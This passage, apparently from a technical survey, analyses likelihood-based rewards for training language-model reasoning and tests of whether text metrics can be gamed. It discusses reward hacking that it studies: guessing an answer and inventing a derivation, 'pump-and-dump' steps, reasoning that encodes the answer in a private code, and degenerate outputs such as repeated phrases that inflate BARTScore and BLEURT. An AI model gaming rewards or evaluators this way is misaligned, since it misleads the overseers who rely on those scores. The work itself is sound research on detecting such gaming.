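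Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length favours short answers. The average reward becomes the sum of P(y) log q(y) / n(y), where n(y) is the length of answer y. This is a log score that weights each answer by P(y) / n(y) instead of P(y), so the best forecast is proportional to those weights. If a one-token answer and a ten-token answer each have probability 0.5, their weights are 0.5 and 0.05, and the best forecast gives the short answer probability 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.909. The average reward for this forecast is -0.168, compared with -0.381 for forecasting the true probabilities.

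Ranking chains also spoils properness. Suppose the answer is "yes" with probability 0.7, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after one chain and 0.9 after another. The overconfident chain ranks first whenever the answer is "yes", which is 70 per cent of the time.

The length adjustment in *NOVER* can also rank a long chain of reasoning above a short one that predicts the answer better. L is 5.61 for 100 tokens of reasoning and 7.91 for 1,000, so the longer chain ties with the shorter one when its log-loss on the answer is 41 per cent higher. A bonus for efficiency goes to chains that are both shorter and lower in perplexity than others, but it uses the same adjusted perplexity, so a short chain gets no bonus over a long one that predicts worse but ranks higher after the adjustment.

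### When each question has one fixed answer

If the model can become certain of the right answer to every question, all six rewards are highest when it gives the reference a probability of one. Log-probability, probability and mean log-probability also rank the chains for a single question in the same order, because each rises whenever the others do.

The mean token probability can rank two chains differently from the probability of the whole answer. If the three tokens of the reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99 after the first chain and 0.6 each after the second, the first chain has the higher mean (0.663 against 0.6). But the model would produce the whole answer less than 1 per cent of the time after the first chain and 21.6 per cent of the time after the second. The model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the reference, so it can easily predict the end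 of a name even if it would rarely have started the name correctly.

Rewards with the same optimum can still focus training on different questions. If the reward is the probability itself, raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.509. If the reward is log-probability, the gains are 2.30 and 0.018 respectively.

In this setting, length only changes how much weight each question gets. If a chain raises the log-probability of every reference token by 0.1 nats, the summed log-probability rises by 0.1 for a one-token answer and by 10 for a 100-token answer, while the mean rises by 0.1 for both. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, divide the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Yu and colleagues note that this step makes dividing by length redundant.

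### JEPO and the log of an average

A model that reasons before it answers gives the reference answer a different probability after each chain of thought. Its overall probability of producing that answer is the average of these probabilities. In expectation, the ordinary log-probability reward is the average of their logs. By Jensen's inequality, this is no higher than the log of the overall probability, so the reward underestimates how well the model forecasts as a whole.

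Suppose half of a model's chains give the reference answer a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The overall probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is -0.69, but the average of the logs is -2.31. Tang and colleagues show that the difference between these two log values is a KL divergence between the model's distribution over chains and the same distribution given that the model produced the reference answer. The divergence is zero only if every chain gives the reference answer the same probability.

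JEPO reduces this gap by averaging the probabilities of several chains before taking the logarithm.

| Chains averaged | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | -2.31 |
| 2 | -1.50 |
| 4 | -0.96 |
| No limit | -0.69 |

With any number of chains, the model can reach JEPO's maximum by giving the true probabilities after every chain, so JEPO keeps the log score's incentive to report true probabilities. As the number of chains grows, JEPO also penalizes chains less for committing to different answers, provided the answers occur in the right proportions.

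JEPO credits each chain with the group's reward minus the log of the average over the other chains. Because that reward depends on all the chains at once, the updates get noisier as the group grows, and the method is harder to run efficiently.

### Clipping low log-probabilities

A developer may want to put a floor under the log-probability so that one terrible forecast doesn't dominate an update. But the floor limits the penalty for being confidently wrong, which can reward overconfidence. With a floor of -3, a model that is 95 per cent sure of an answer averages -0.199 if it reports 95 per cent and -0.150 if it reports 100 per cent. Reporting 100 per cent scores better whenever the model's confidence is above about 87 per cent. A floor of -10 does much less damage, because reporting 100 per cent then scores better only if the model's doubt is below about one in 8,000.

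However, a floor of -10 on the log-probability of a whole long answer would give nearly every chain the same reward. For example, a 100-token answer with an average log-probability of -1.1 per token scores -110, well below the floor. Applying the floor to each token avoids this but brings back some overconfidence at every token.

RLPR has a different kind of floor. Yu and colleagues subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, then raise negative results to zero. The subtraction alone is harmless, because the reasoning can't affect the baseline. But the floor gives a chain that makes the answer less probable the same reward, zero, as one that changes nothing. Suppose one style of reasoning always raises the score by 0.05, while another raises it by 0.3 half the time and lowers it by 0.3 otherwise. The risky style doesn't improve the score on average, but after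 clipping it earns an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the reliable style.

### A direct comparison on short answers

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared most of these rewards under the same conditions. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with three billion parameters each. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), have mostly long answers and about 50,000 training examples each.

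The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning with exact matching, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to give the reference answer without reasoning. For the short answers, the model wrote 32 chains per question. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, first when the model always took its most likely next token and then when it sampled from its probabilities. Each result averages two runs.

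| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Exact match | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |
| Plain probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
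| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

All the likelihood rewards performed similarly when the model took its likeliest tokens. They usually did slightly better than exact matching, though the two log-probability rewards did slightly worse for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With sampling, plain probability was clearly better than log-probability. The theory predicts this because a model that gives calibrated probabilities to wrong answers will sometimes produce them, while the linear score rewards concentrating probability on the likeliest answer.

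The perplexity of the reference answers shows the cost of that concentration. Lower is better.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.29 | 8.92 | 137.25 | 13.12 |
| Exact match | 13.87 | 8.25 | 16.89 | 34.85 |
| Log-probability | 2.21 | 1.55 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Mean log-probability | 2.25 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 2.02 |
| Plain probability | 7.14 | 5.85 | 10.28 | 15.28 |
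| Mean token probability | 2.95 | 1.97 | 3.71 | 2.33 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 2.63 | 1.99 | 2.74 | 2.14 |

These perplexities use one chain at a time, so they also penalise a model whose chains disagree. Averaging over 32 chains removes most of that penalty. For Llama on MATH, this averaging improves the average log-probability per token from -1.97 to -1.32 after training on plain probability, and from -0.79 to -0.68 after training on log-probability. Disagreement between chains therefore explains some, but not most, of the difference between the two rewards.

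Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared JEPO with the other rewards using four chains per question. In all four settings, JEPO had a higher success rate than log-probability when answers were sampled (for example, 42.6 against 36.4 per cent for Qwen on MATH), but worse perplexity. They saw no strong difference in success when the model always chose its most likely token, and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worthwhile.

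### Long answers and disappearing reasoning

The results for long answers were very different. The next table shows perplexity, then the average reasoning length in tokens, including about five tokens of formatting.

| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
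| Mean log-probability | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| Plain probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

The models learned nothing about the proofs when the reward was plain probability, because its values were too small. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of -1.1 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. A chain that raises the total log-probability by 10 nats makes the answer 22,000 times as probable, but the reward is still close to zero.

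The log-probability rewards matched supervised fine-tuning, but only after the models had almost stopped reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause. Before training, shorter reasoning chains tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability than longer chains for the same question, so training initially favoured short chains. On the short-answer datasets, the reasoning also shrank at first, but later recovered.

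They tried to prevent the collapse by penalising short reasoning and by keeping the model closer to its original behaviour. Both measures preserved the reasoning but made the answers less probable. They also tried teaching a model to predict answers after its own reasoning chains before starting reinforcement learning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity was no better than after supervised fine-tuning.

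Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that longer chains may need more training because it is harder to tell which of many tokens helped. Another possibility is that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer. Tang and colleagues eventually got better likelihoods on long proofs with JEPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but they trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches.

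*NOVER* reports better results for reasoning before free-form answers. Trained with its method, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 47.3 per cent across seven datasets, including story writing and translation, compared with 38.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible because *NOVER* evaluated the answers the model wrote, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well a model predicts reference answers. Nobody has shown which feature of NOVER's method accounts for the gain.

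### RLPR and the methods of 2026

Yu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Their model averaged 53.6 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for VeriFree, 52.6 for a rule-based verifier and 52.0 for a method that checks answers with a separately trained model. The gain over VeriFree was largest on TheoremQA, which tests the ability to apply theorems, with accuracy of 55.4 per cent against 47.6.

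Comparing RLPR with VeriFree does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the methods differ in other ways. RLPR subtracts a baseline and drops questions whose reasoning chains earn similar rewards, while VeriFree trains only on answers shorter than seven tokens. Under matched conditions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that when the models always chose the most likely next token, it made little difference whether the reward was the probability of the whole answer or the mean probability of its tokens.

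Mean token probability seems to separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, cites a result in which this score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. The review also warns that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. If the reference answer is "8/5", a model that answers "8/5" half the time and "1.6" the other half is always right, but earns a plain probability of only 0.5.

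*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) addresses this by letting the model write its own answer, then measuring how probable the reference is given that answer. A model that has written "1.6" should assign a higher probability to "8/5", so the paraphrase earns partial credit. *DARL* (2026) also tries to preserve a variety of answers during training.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) rewards each chain by its summed log-probability, then divides the credit unevenly among the chain's tokens. A token gets more credit if it is more probable under the model with the answer in its prompt than under the original model without the answer. The method limits the size of this adjustment so that it can't turn a reward into a penalty.

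| Training | Mathematics and science | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.76% | 31.21% |
| Correct or incorrect | 31.48% | 34.56% |
| Log-probability | 31.49% | 36.37% |
| Log-probability with token credit, no limits | 31.93% | 34.31% |
| Full GeneralThinker | 33.97% | 37.04% |

Log-probability alone helped on general questions but made no difference in mathematics and science. Without limits on the token credit, training became unstable and the gain on general questions disappeared.

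Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a worse result with likelihood alone. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the mean log-probability of the answer after the full chain of reasoning averaged 60.5 per cent on four text benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model and 63.9 for one trained with a correct-or-incorrect reward. Scoring the answer after every step of reasoning and adding a reward for correctness raised the average to 65.1. These are single runs, but together with the mixed results in GeneralThinker they are a reason not to rely on likelihood alone where a program can check the answers.

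### When the model being trained is also the scorer

In peer prediction, a reviewer has read the paper and so has information that the scorer lacks. A model that writes its reasoning from the question alone has no extra information. By the data-processing inequality, its reasoning can't contain anything about the answer that the question lacks, so a perfect scorer would give the answer the same probability whatever reasoning preceded it. Reasoning helps real models because they can't do all the necessary computation at once. Any text that reduces the scorer's error therefore earns reward, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

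Training also changes the scorer. Each update makes well-rewarded chains more probable, but it can also teach the model to give the reference answer after whatever chain it wrote. This second effect is equally strong for every chain when the reward is the answer's log-probability. When the reward is the probability q itself, the effect is proportional to q, because the gradient of q is q times the gradient of log q.

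Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with a reasoning chain that concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Log-probability training still pushes the model to answer 6 after that chain, whereas training on plain probability gives the chain little weight because 6 is improbable after it. They suggest that log-probability training could therefore weaken the link between reasoning and answers, but they did not measure this effect. The similar success rates in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it occurs, because they measure answers rather than reasoning.

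If such training continued long enough, "7 apples" could become a reliable signal for the answer 6. The model would have learned a private code, much as reviewers can swap "good" and "bad" without losing any reward if the scorer is refitted to their reports. One check is to have a separate verifier, which would not have learned the code, predict the answer from the question and the reasoning, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) does.

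*NOVER* slows these changes by scoring with a copy of the model that moves a tenth of the way towards the current version every 100 steps. It argues that the model does not evaluate itself because the reference answer is fixed. But the model still determines how much any piece of reasoning counts as support for that answer. A completely frozen scorer could not develop a shared code with the trained model, though its scores could become a poor guide as that model changes.

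### Stating the answer early

A model could guess an answer at the start and invent a derivation afterwards. Whether this increases its expected reward depends on which reward is used. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to the answer 6 and 0.4 to 7, and that writing "the answer is 6" would raise its probability for 6 to 0.98.

| Reward | Average without a guess | Average after guessing 6 |
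|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| Log-probability | -0.673 | -1.577 |

Plain probability rewards a guess, while log-probability penalises it heavily. But if the model has memorised the answer, it scores well under both rewards by stating the answer immediately, and an invented derivation does not lower its reward.

Clear cases of models learning to disguise guesses under a likelihood reward are hard to find. The best-documented unintended result is the collapse of reasoning on long answers, but that happened because the reward favoured less reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term implicit reward hacking for the harder case, in which plausible but fabricated reasoning hides the shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding the final answer encourages models to guess and then verify, since guessing is better than giving up,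 but it does not claim to have shown the cause.

Methods that reward individual steps or tokens create further opportunities to game the reward. Wang and colleagues worried about "pump-and-dump" reasoning, which lowers the answer's probability so that a later step can earn credit for restoring it. They credit a step only for the amount by which it raises the answer's log-probability above its previous highest value. For example, if the value goes from -3 to -4 and then to -2, the last step earns 1 instead of 2. They acknowledge that an invalid step can still earn credit if it makes the reference answer more probable. Piao and Park similarly warn that their token credit may follow "answer-revealing cues". A token that states the answer is one example, because it becomes much more probable once the model has seen the answer.

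*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) defends directly against leaked answers in a different setting, where one model learns to rewrite questions so that another can solve them. It penalises rewrites that make the answer too much easier for a judge to predict. The same penalty would not work for a model's own reasoning, because good reasoning should make the answer more predictable.

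## Testing whether a score can be gamed

A bound on the scorer's error limits how much a generator can gain by gaming a score, but it doesn't show whether any real text achieves that gain. To find out, a designer has to alter texts and see what happens to their scores. A complete test has four steps:

1. Score ordinary texts and check that the scores correlate with human ratings.
2. Remove information from the texts and check that the scores fall.
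3. Alter the texts in ways that add no information, such as padding, and check that the scores do not rise.
4. Train a model to write texts that score as highly as possible, and check whether those texts are any good.

In their 2026 paper on text metrics, Xu and colleagues note that researchers usually judge a metric only by its correlation with human ratings. This correlation is weak evidence of whether the metric can be gamed, because people normally rate texts that were not written to raise the score. Xu and colleagues propose the first three steps as a common standard and recommend the fourth for future work.

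### Perturbations and the paired test

The table lists perturbations that Xu and colleagues collected, mostly from earlier studies.

| Perturbation | What the tester does | The score should |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Swaps the text for one about a different item | Fall |
| Sentence deletion | Deletes every other sentence | Fall |
| Deletion and completion | Deletes every other sentence and has a language model fill the gaps | Fall |
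| Surface report | Has a model write a new text from very little, such as a paper's abstract | Fall |
| Compression | Cuts the text to about a tenth of its length | Fall |
| Opinion flip | Reverses the verdict but keeps the topic and structure | Fall |
| Rephrasing | Has a model change the style but keep the meaning | Not rise |
| Padding | Adds the same empty sentences to every text | Not rise |
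| Opinion shift | Makes all claims more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme | Not rise |

Deletion and completion is a useful test because the text loses content but keeps its length and fluency. A metric that penalises plain deletion but not deletion with completion may be measuring length.

The tester scores each text before and after the change, against the same reference, and averages the differences. A paired t-test shows whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose padding raises scores by 1 on average, and the standard deviation is 20 for the scores and 5 for the changes. With 300 texts, the standard error of the average change is 5/√300 = 0.29, so the tester will probably detect the rise. If she compared 300 padded texts with 300 different unpadded ones, the standard error would be 1.63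 and she would probably miss it.

Metrics use different scales, so testers divide the average change by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (mean after − mean before) / √[(variance before + variance after) / 2]

In the padding example, d is 1/20 = 0.05. An effect size of -0.40 means the change lowered the average score by 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, an intact text about one item then outscores a damaged text about another only 61 per cent of the time. A metric can therefore pass the test with a tiny p-value and still be unreliable for judging single texts.

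### GEM

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduced GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. It scores a candidate as log q(y given x) − log q(y), which is Lu and colleagues' peer prediction score with the baseline subtracted. GPT-4o first rewrites both texts in a standard style, and Llama-3.1 8B then computes the probabilities. A variant, GEM-S, conditions both terms on a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract.

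The first test compared GEM scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The BARTScore rows use the same Llama model as GEM.

| Metric | Rank correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.537 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM without rewriting | 0.300 |
| BARTScore, candidate to reference | 0.164 |
| BARTScore, both directions | -0.237 |
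| BARTScore, reference to candidate | -0.511 |

The score in the bottom row is based on the probability of the review itself, and it tended to rank better reviews lower. Better reviews are probably longer and more specific, which lowers their probability.

The perturbation tests used 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. For each paper, one human review was scored against two others. The table shows effect sizes.

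| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | -0.401 | -0.409 | -1.290 |
| Delete and fill the gaps | -0.308 | -0.206 | -0.417 |
| Replace with a review based only on the abstract | -0.191 | -0.566 | +0.715 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | -0.058 | -0.046 | +0.187 |
| Rephrase with Llama-3.1 | -0.107 | -0.114 | +0.104 |
| Pad with empty sentences | -0.063 | -0.070 | +0.105 |

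GEM and GEM-S passed every test. The judge was much more sensitive to missing sentences, but it scored reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. It also gave significantly higher scores after all three manipulations. Rephrasing raised its scores by only about a seventh as much as deletion lowered them, so a reviewer would gain more by restoring missing content, but one with nothing to add could still gain by rephrasing.

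Xu and colleagues then used GEM to build GRE-bench, a benchmark in which language models review the ICLR papers and GEM compares their reviews with human ones. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, and newer versions higher than older ones. The scorer's size made little difference to the rankings, which had a correlation of 0.93 between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama scorers.

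Several large models outscored the human reviewers under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. The human reviewers came first when the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that models are good at repeating what authors say about their own work, while people tend to leave it out. The ranking of people and models therefore depends on what the designer puts in the synopsis.

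Using each year's new papers makes it less likely that models have memorised the reference reviews, but the benchmark still needs reviews that contain original human judgements. If every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GEM could unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

### TVD-MI

GEM works only with models that reveal token probabilities. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead ask a language model, which they call the critic, whether two texts come from the same source. Their score, TVD-MI, is

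share of matched pairs that the critic recognises + share of mismatched pairs that it rejects − 1

A matched pair might be two summaries of the same article, and a mismatched pair two summaries of different articles. If the critic correctly labels 90 per cent of the matched pairs and 95 per cent of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. If all the summaries are so vague that the critic labels every pair "same source", the score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The score estimates a lower bound on the total variation distance between matched and mismatched pairs, which can't exceed 1.

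Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation partly because of a theorem about sample size. Suppose an evaluator uses N pairs of texts to set a lower bound on the information two sources share, without assuming anything about the pairs' distribution. For ordinary mutual information, the bound can't reliably exceed log(2kN²), where 1/k is part of the allowed probability of error. Raising this limit by 10 nats therefore takes e⁵, or about 148, times as many pairs. For total variation, the limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is close to the maximum even for small samples. However, the theorem covers methods that only count how often texts recur, so it doesn't directly apply to a critic that uses their content.

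The tests of TVD-MI covered two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one set of conference reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each text under different instructions. Some called for accuracy, sometimes in an unusual style, while others called for deception or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic.

The effect size between good-faith and problematic texts ranged from 1.82 on conference reviews to 7.23 on summaries of Reddit posts. When GPT-4o-mini instead judged quality without seeing the source, it preferred the problematic texts on three of the ten datasets. A judge that could see the source is a fairer comparison, because a judge without the source had no way to recognise an invented fact. The judge with the source had an effect size above 0.5 on nine datasets and beat TVD-MI on two of them.

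The effect size of 7 seems to describe averages over many pairs, so it probably doesn't mean that single scores are almost perfectly separated. Robertson and Koyejo also measured how often a pair of faithful texts outscored a pair with one faithful and one problematic text. With TVD-MI, the faithful pair scored higher 70 to 77 per cent of the time in translation and summarisation, and 54 per cent of the time for conference reviews. If single scores were roughly normal, 77 per cent would correspond to an effect size of about 1.

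Some individual results are also less reassuring than the averages. On news articles, summaries with an invented conspiracy theory averaged 0.623 under TVD-MI, compared with 0.636 for summaries written by people. The judge did far worse, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.703 and the human ones 0.234 even when it was shown the article. On conference reviews, though, TVD-MI gave human reviews 0.818, below the 0.894 it gave low-effort reviews by GPT-4o-mini. Model-written reviews may have been easier for the critic to match because so many of the texts came from the same model.

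Robertson and Koyejo then altered the Reddit summaries in four ways: flipping the case of letters at regular intervals, adding formatting tags, adding a string of Xs, and inserting short codes. The alterations left most of TVD-MI's ranking intact, and it still ranked faithful pairs higher 71 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 67 per cent for the judge with the source. But its average score rose after every alteration, by 0.03 to 0.11, although the smallest rise was within the margin of error.

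They did not test writers who deliberately maximise overlap, for instance by including every detail of the source, useful or not. This seems a promising attack, because the critic is instructed to look for shared details, facts and names.

### Twelve designs on seven datasets

In 2026, Xu and colleagues compared GEM and TVD-MI under the same conditions. They used ICLR 2026 reviews, two collections of student reviews, two summarisation datasets and two question-answering datasets. They treated each metric as a combination of three choices:

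- **Information measure:** ordinary mutual information or total variation.
- **Estimation:** a direct estimate of how much the candidate changes the reference's probability, or a contrast between the right reference and references for other items.
- **Scorer and text unit:** token probabilities from Llama-3.1 8B, or answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 about either whole texts or single statements.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 designs, including GEM, TVD-MI and Lu and colleagues' Judgment method. The most successful new design applies TVD-MI's approach to individual claims. Haiku splits the reference into claims, then checks whether the candidate supports each one. The score is the share of claims the candidate supports in its own reference minus the average share it supports in references for other items. If a candidate supports six of ten claims in its own reference and an average of one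 in ten in the others, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A vague candidate that supports four in ten claims in every reference scores zero.

Four of the datasets have numerical human ratings. The next table shows rank correlations with them.

| Metric | Student reviews, algorithms | Student reviews, machine learning | News summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
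| TVD-MI | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 |
| Judgment method | 0.254 | 0.307 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.539 | 0.631 | 0.477 | 0.256 |

Judges had the highest correlations on all four datasets. The information-based metrics did poorly on summaries and medical answers, where the best correlation was 0.228. Direct estimates of total variation from Haiku's answers mostly had negative correlations. Their failure on ordinary texts is not surprising, because the same formula can give gibberish a high score for making the reference less probable.

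Testing every design with every perturbation would have taken too many resources, so Xu and colleagues continued with GEM, TVD-MI and the statement-level metric. A metric failed a degradation test if its score did not fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if its score rose significantly.

| Metric | Failed degradation tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
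| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level metric | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 10 | 26 |

Judges correlated best with human ratings but failed by far the most manipulation tests. Haiku failed 20 of these tests when it graded texts directly and none when it checked statements for the new metric. This comparison is good evidence that what a model is asked to do can matter more than which model is used.

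Five of GEM's seven manipulation failures were on ICLR 2026 reviews. In one of the five, rephrasing raised GEM's score, which it had not done in the 2024 experiment. Xu and colleagues suspect that their new instructions were stronger, because they let the model reorganise the review as well as improve the language. The effect on GEM's score was small, at 0.07 ± 0.05, compared with 0.25 ± 0.09 for Sonnet and 0.17 ± 0.10 for GPT-5-mini (all margins here are 95 per cent confidence intervals).

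Surface reports were hard for every metric and accounted for all three of the statement-level metric's failed degradation tests. Scores from the information-based metrics sometimes didn't fall, but none rose significantly, whereas the judges' scores often did. Sonnet's scores rose by 0.28 on news summaries, 0.69 on long answers to general questions and 1.18 on medical answers. GPT-5-mini's rose by 0.51 on the general answers and 1.01 on the medical ones, with no clear change on summaries.

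The judge may have been right to prefer the surface reports on medical questions. Each is a new answer that Haiku wrote from the question alone, and it may be better than the original. The judge's preference is harder to justify for summaries, because the model wrote them from only the headline and first paragraph of each article.

### When a pass means little

A metric that gives every text the same score passes all 30 manipulation tests because its score never rises, but it fails all 37 degradation tests. A very noisy metric does nearly as well on the manipulation tests, since random variation hides any increase. Finding no significant rise is therefore evidence of robustness only if the same metric reliably detects lost information.

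TVD-MI, for example, failed 15 degradation tests, and its scores for medical answers rose by 0.34 ± 0.17 when a model compressed them. It passed every manipulation test, but that record depends on its wide margins of error. It passed when rephrasing medical answers raised its score by 0.08 ± 0.15, while GEM failed when rephrasing conference reviews raised its score by 0.07 ± 0.05. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so TVD-MI would need about nine times as many texts to match GEM's precision.

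The statement-level metric's record is more convincing. It detected 34 of 37 degradations, and most of its margins under manipulation were between 0.06 and 0.10, so the tests would probably have detected a much larger rise. GEM's seven failures in 30 tests are more than the one or two expected by chance, but most are small.

A designer can keep a noisy result from passing by setting a limit on the rise in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie below it. If she decides that a rise of 0.10 would be harmless, a result of 0.02 ± 0.05 passes, but 0.02 ± 0.15 is inconclusive, and she needs more data. She should also compare each rise with how much the metric changes under real degradations, rather than divide it by the spread of the scores, which makes every effect look small on a noisy metric.

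### What fixed perturbations miss

Even a precise test covers only the changes that the tester thought of. The statement-level metric has a plausible weakness that none of the 12 perturbations covers. It rewards a review for supporting the reference's claims but does not directly penalise false claims that the reference doesn't mention. Suppose an honest review supports four of the reference's ten claims and 5 per cent of the claims in unrelated references, so its score is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The reviewer then adds twenty guesses about flaws in the paper. If two of them match further claims in the reference, and support for unrelated references rises to 10 per cent, the score rises to 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, although most of the guesses may be wrong.

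Guessing could raise the metric's score even though, by the data-processing inequality, it can't raise the true mutual information. The metric usually underestimates the true value, so its score can rise without exceeding it.

A training procedure can find such weaknesses without anyone thinking of them first. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) took models that already translated well and trained them directly against six metrics. For each source sentence, the model produced 12 candidate translations, the metric scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. They did this for English paired with German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions.

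Training translation models to improve their BARTScore ruined the translations in five of the six language directions. From German to English, BARTScore improved by 39 per cent while BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 99.7 per cent. Many of the outputs were just "Mallorca!" repeated, regardless of the German source. The two most common versions, which differed only in the number of repetitions, made up about 9 per cent of the test outputs.

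BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings, failed in a different way. When translating from English to German, the model learned to produce a clumsy compliment about a hotel's location and staff. Two versions that differed by one capital letter made up 36 per cent of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data and suspect that the same data also biased BLEURT.

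The BARTScore result depends on the direction of the score. For translation into English, Yan and colleagues averaged the reference-to-candidate and candidate-to-reference directions. For translation out of English, they used the probability of the candidate given the source. Every run therefore rewarded the candidate for its own probability, which should produce repetitive text. The collapse is strong evidence against training on the candidate's own probability, but not against training on how well the candidate predicts the reference.

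Yan and colleagues also trained a model with only the candidate-to-reference direction, which is a reference-prediction score. The model learned "universal suffixes", meaningless endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. This also fits the theory, because a correct translation followed by meaningless text can predict the reference as well as the translation alone. A designer who uses a reference-prediction score as a reward therefore needs another way to penalise superfluous text.

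Yan and colleagues noticed the collapses because other metrics fell sharply while the metric used for training rose. Counting repeated outputs would also have revealed them. The entropy of the BLEURT-trained model's outputs was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, while the human translations were all or nearly all different. Training on the average of BLEURT and BERTScore, a metric that compares words, restored the variety, as did pairing BLEURT with another learned metric. But Yan and colleagues warn that comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw that all of them share.

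### Recent tests with an optimiser

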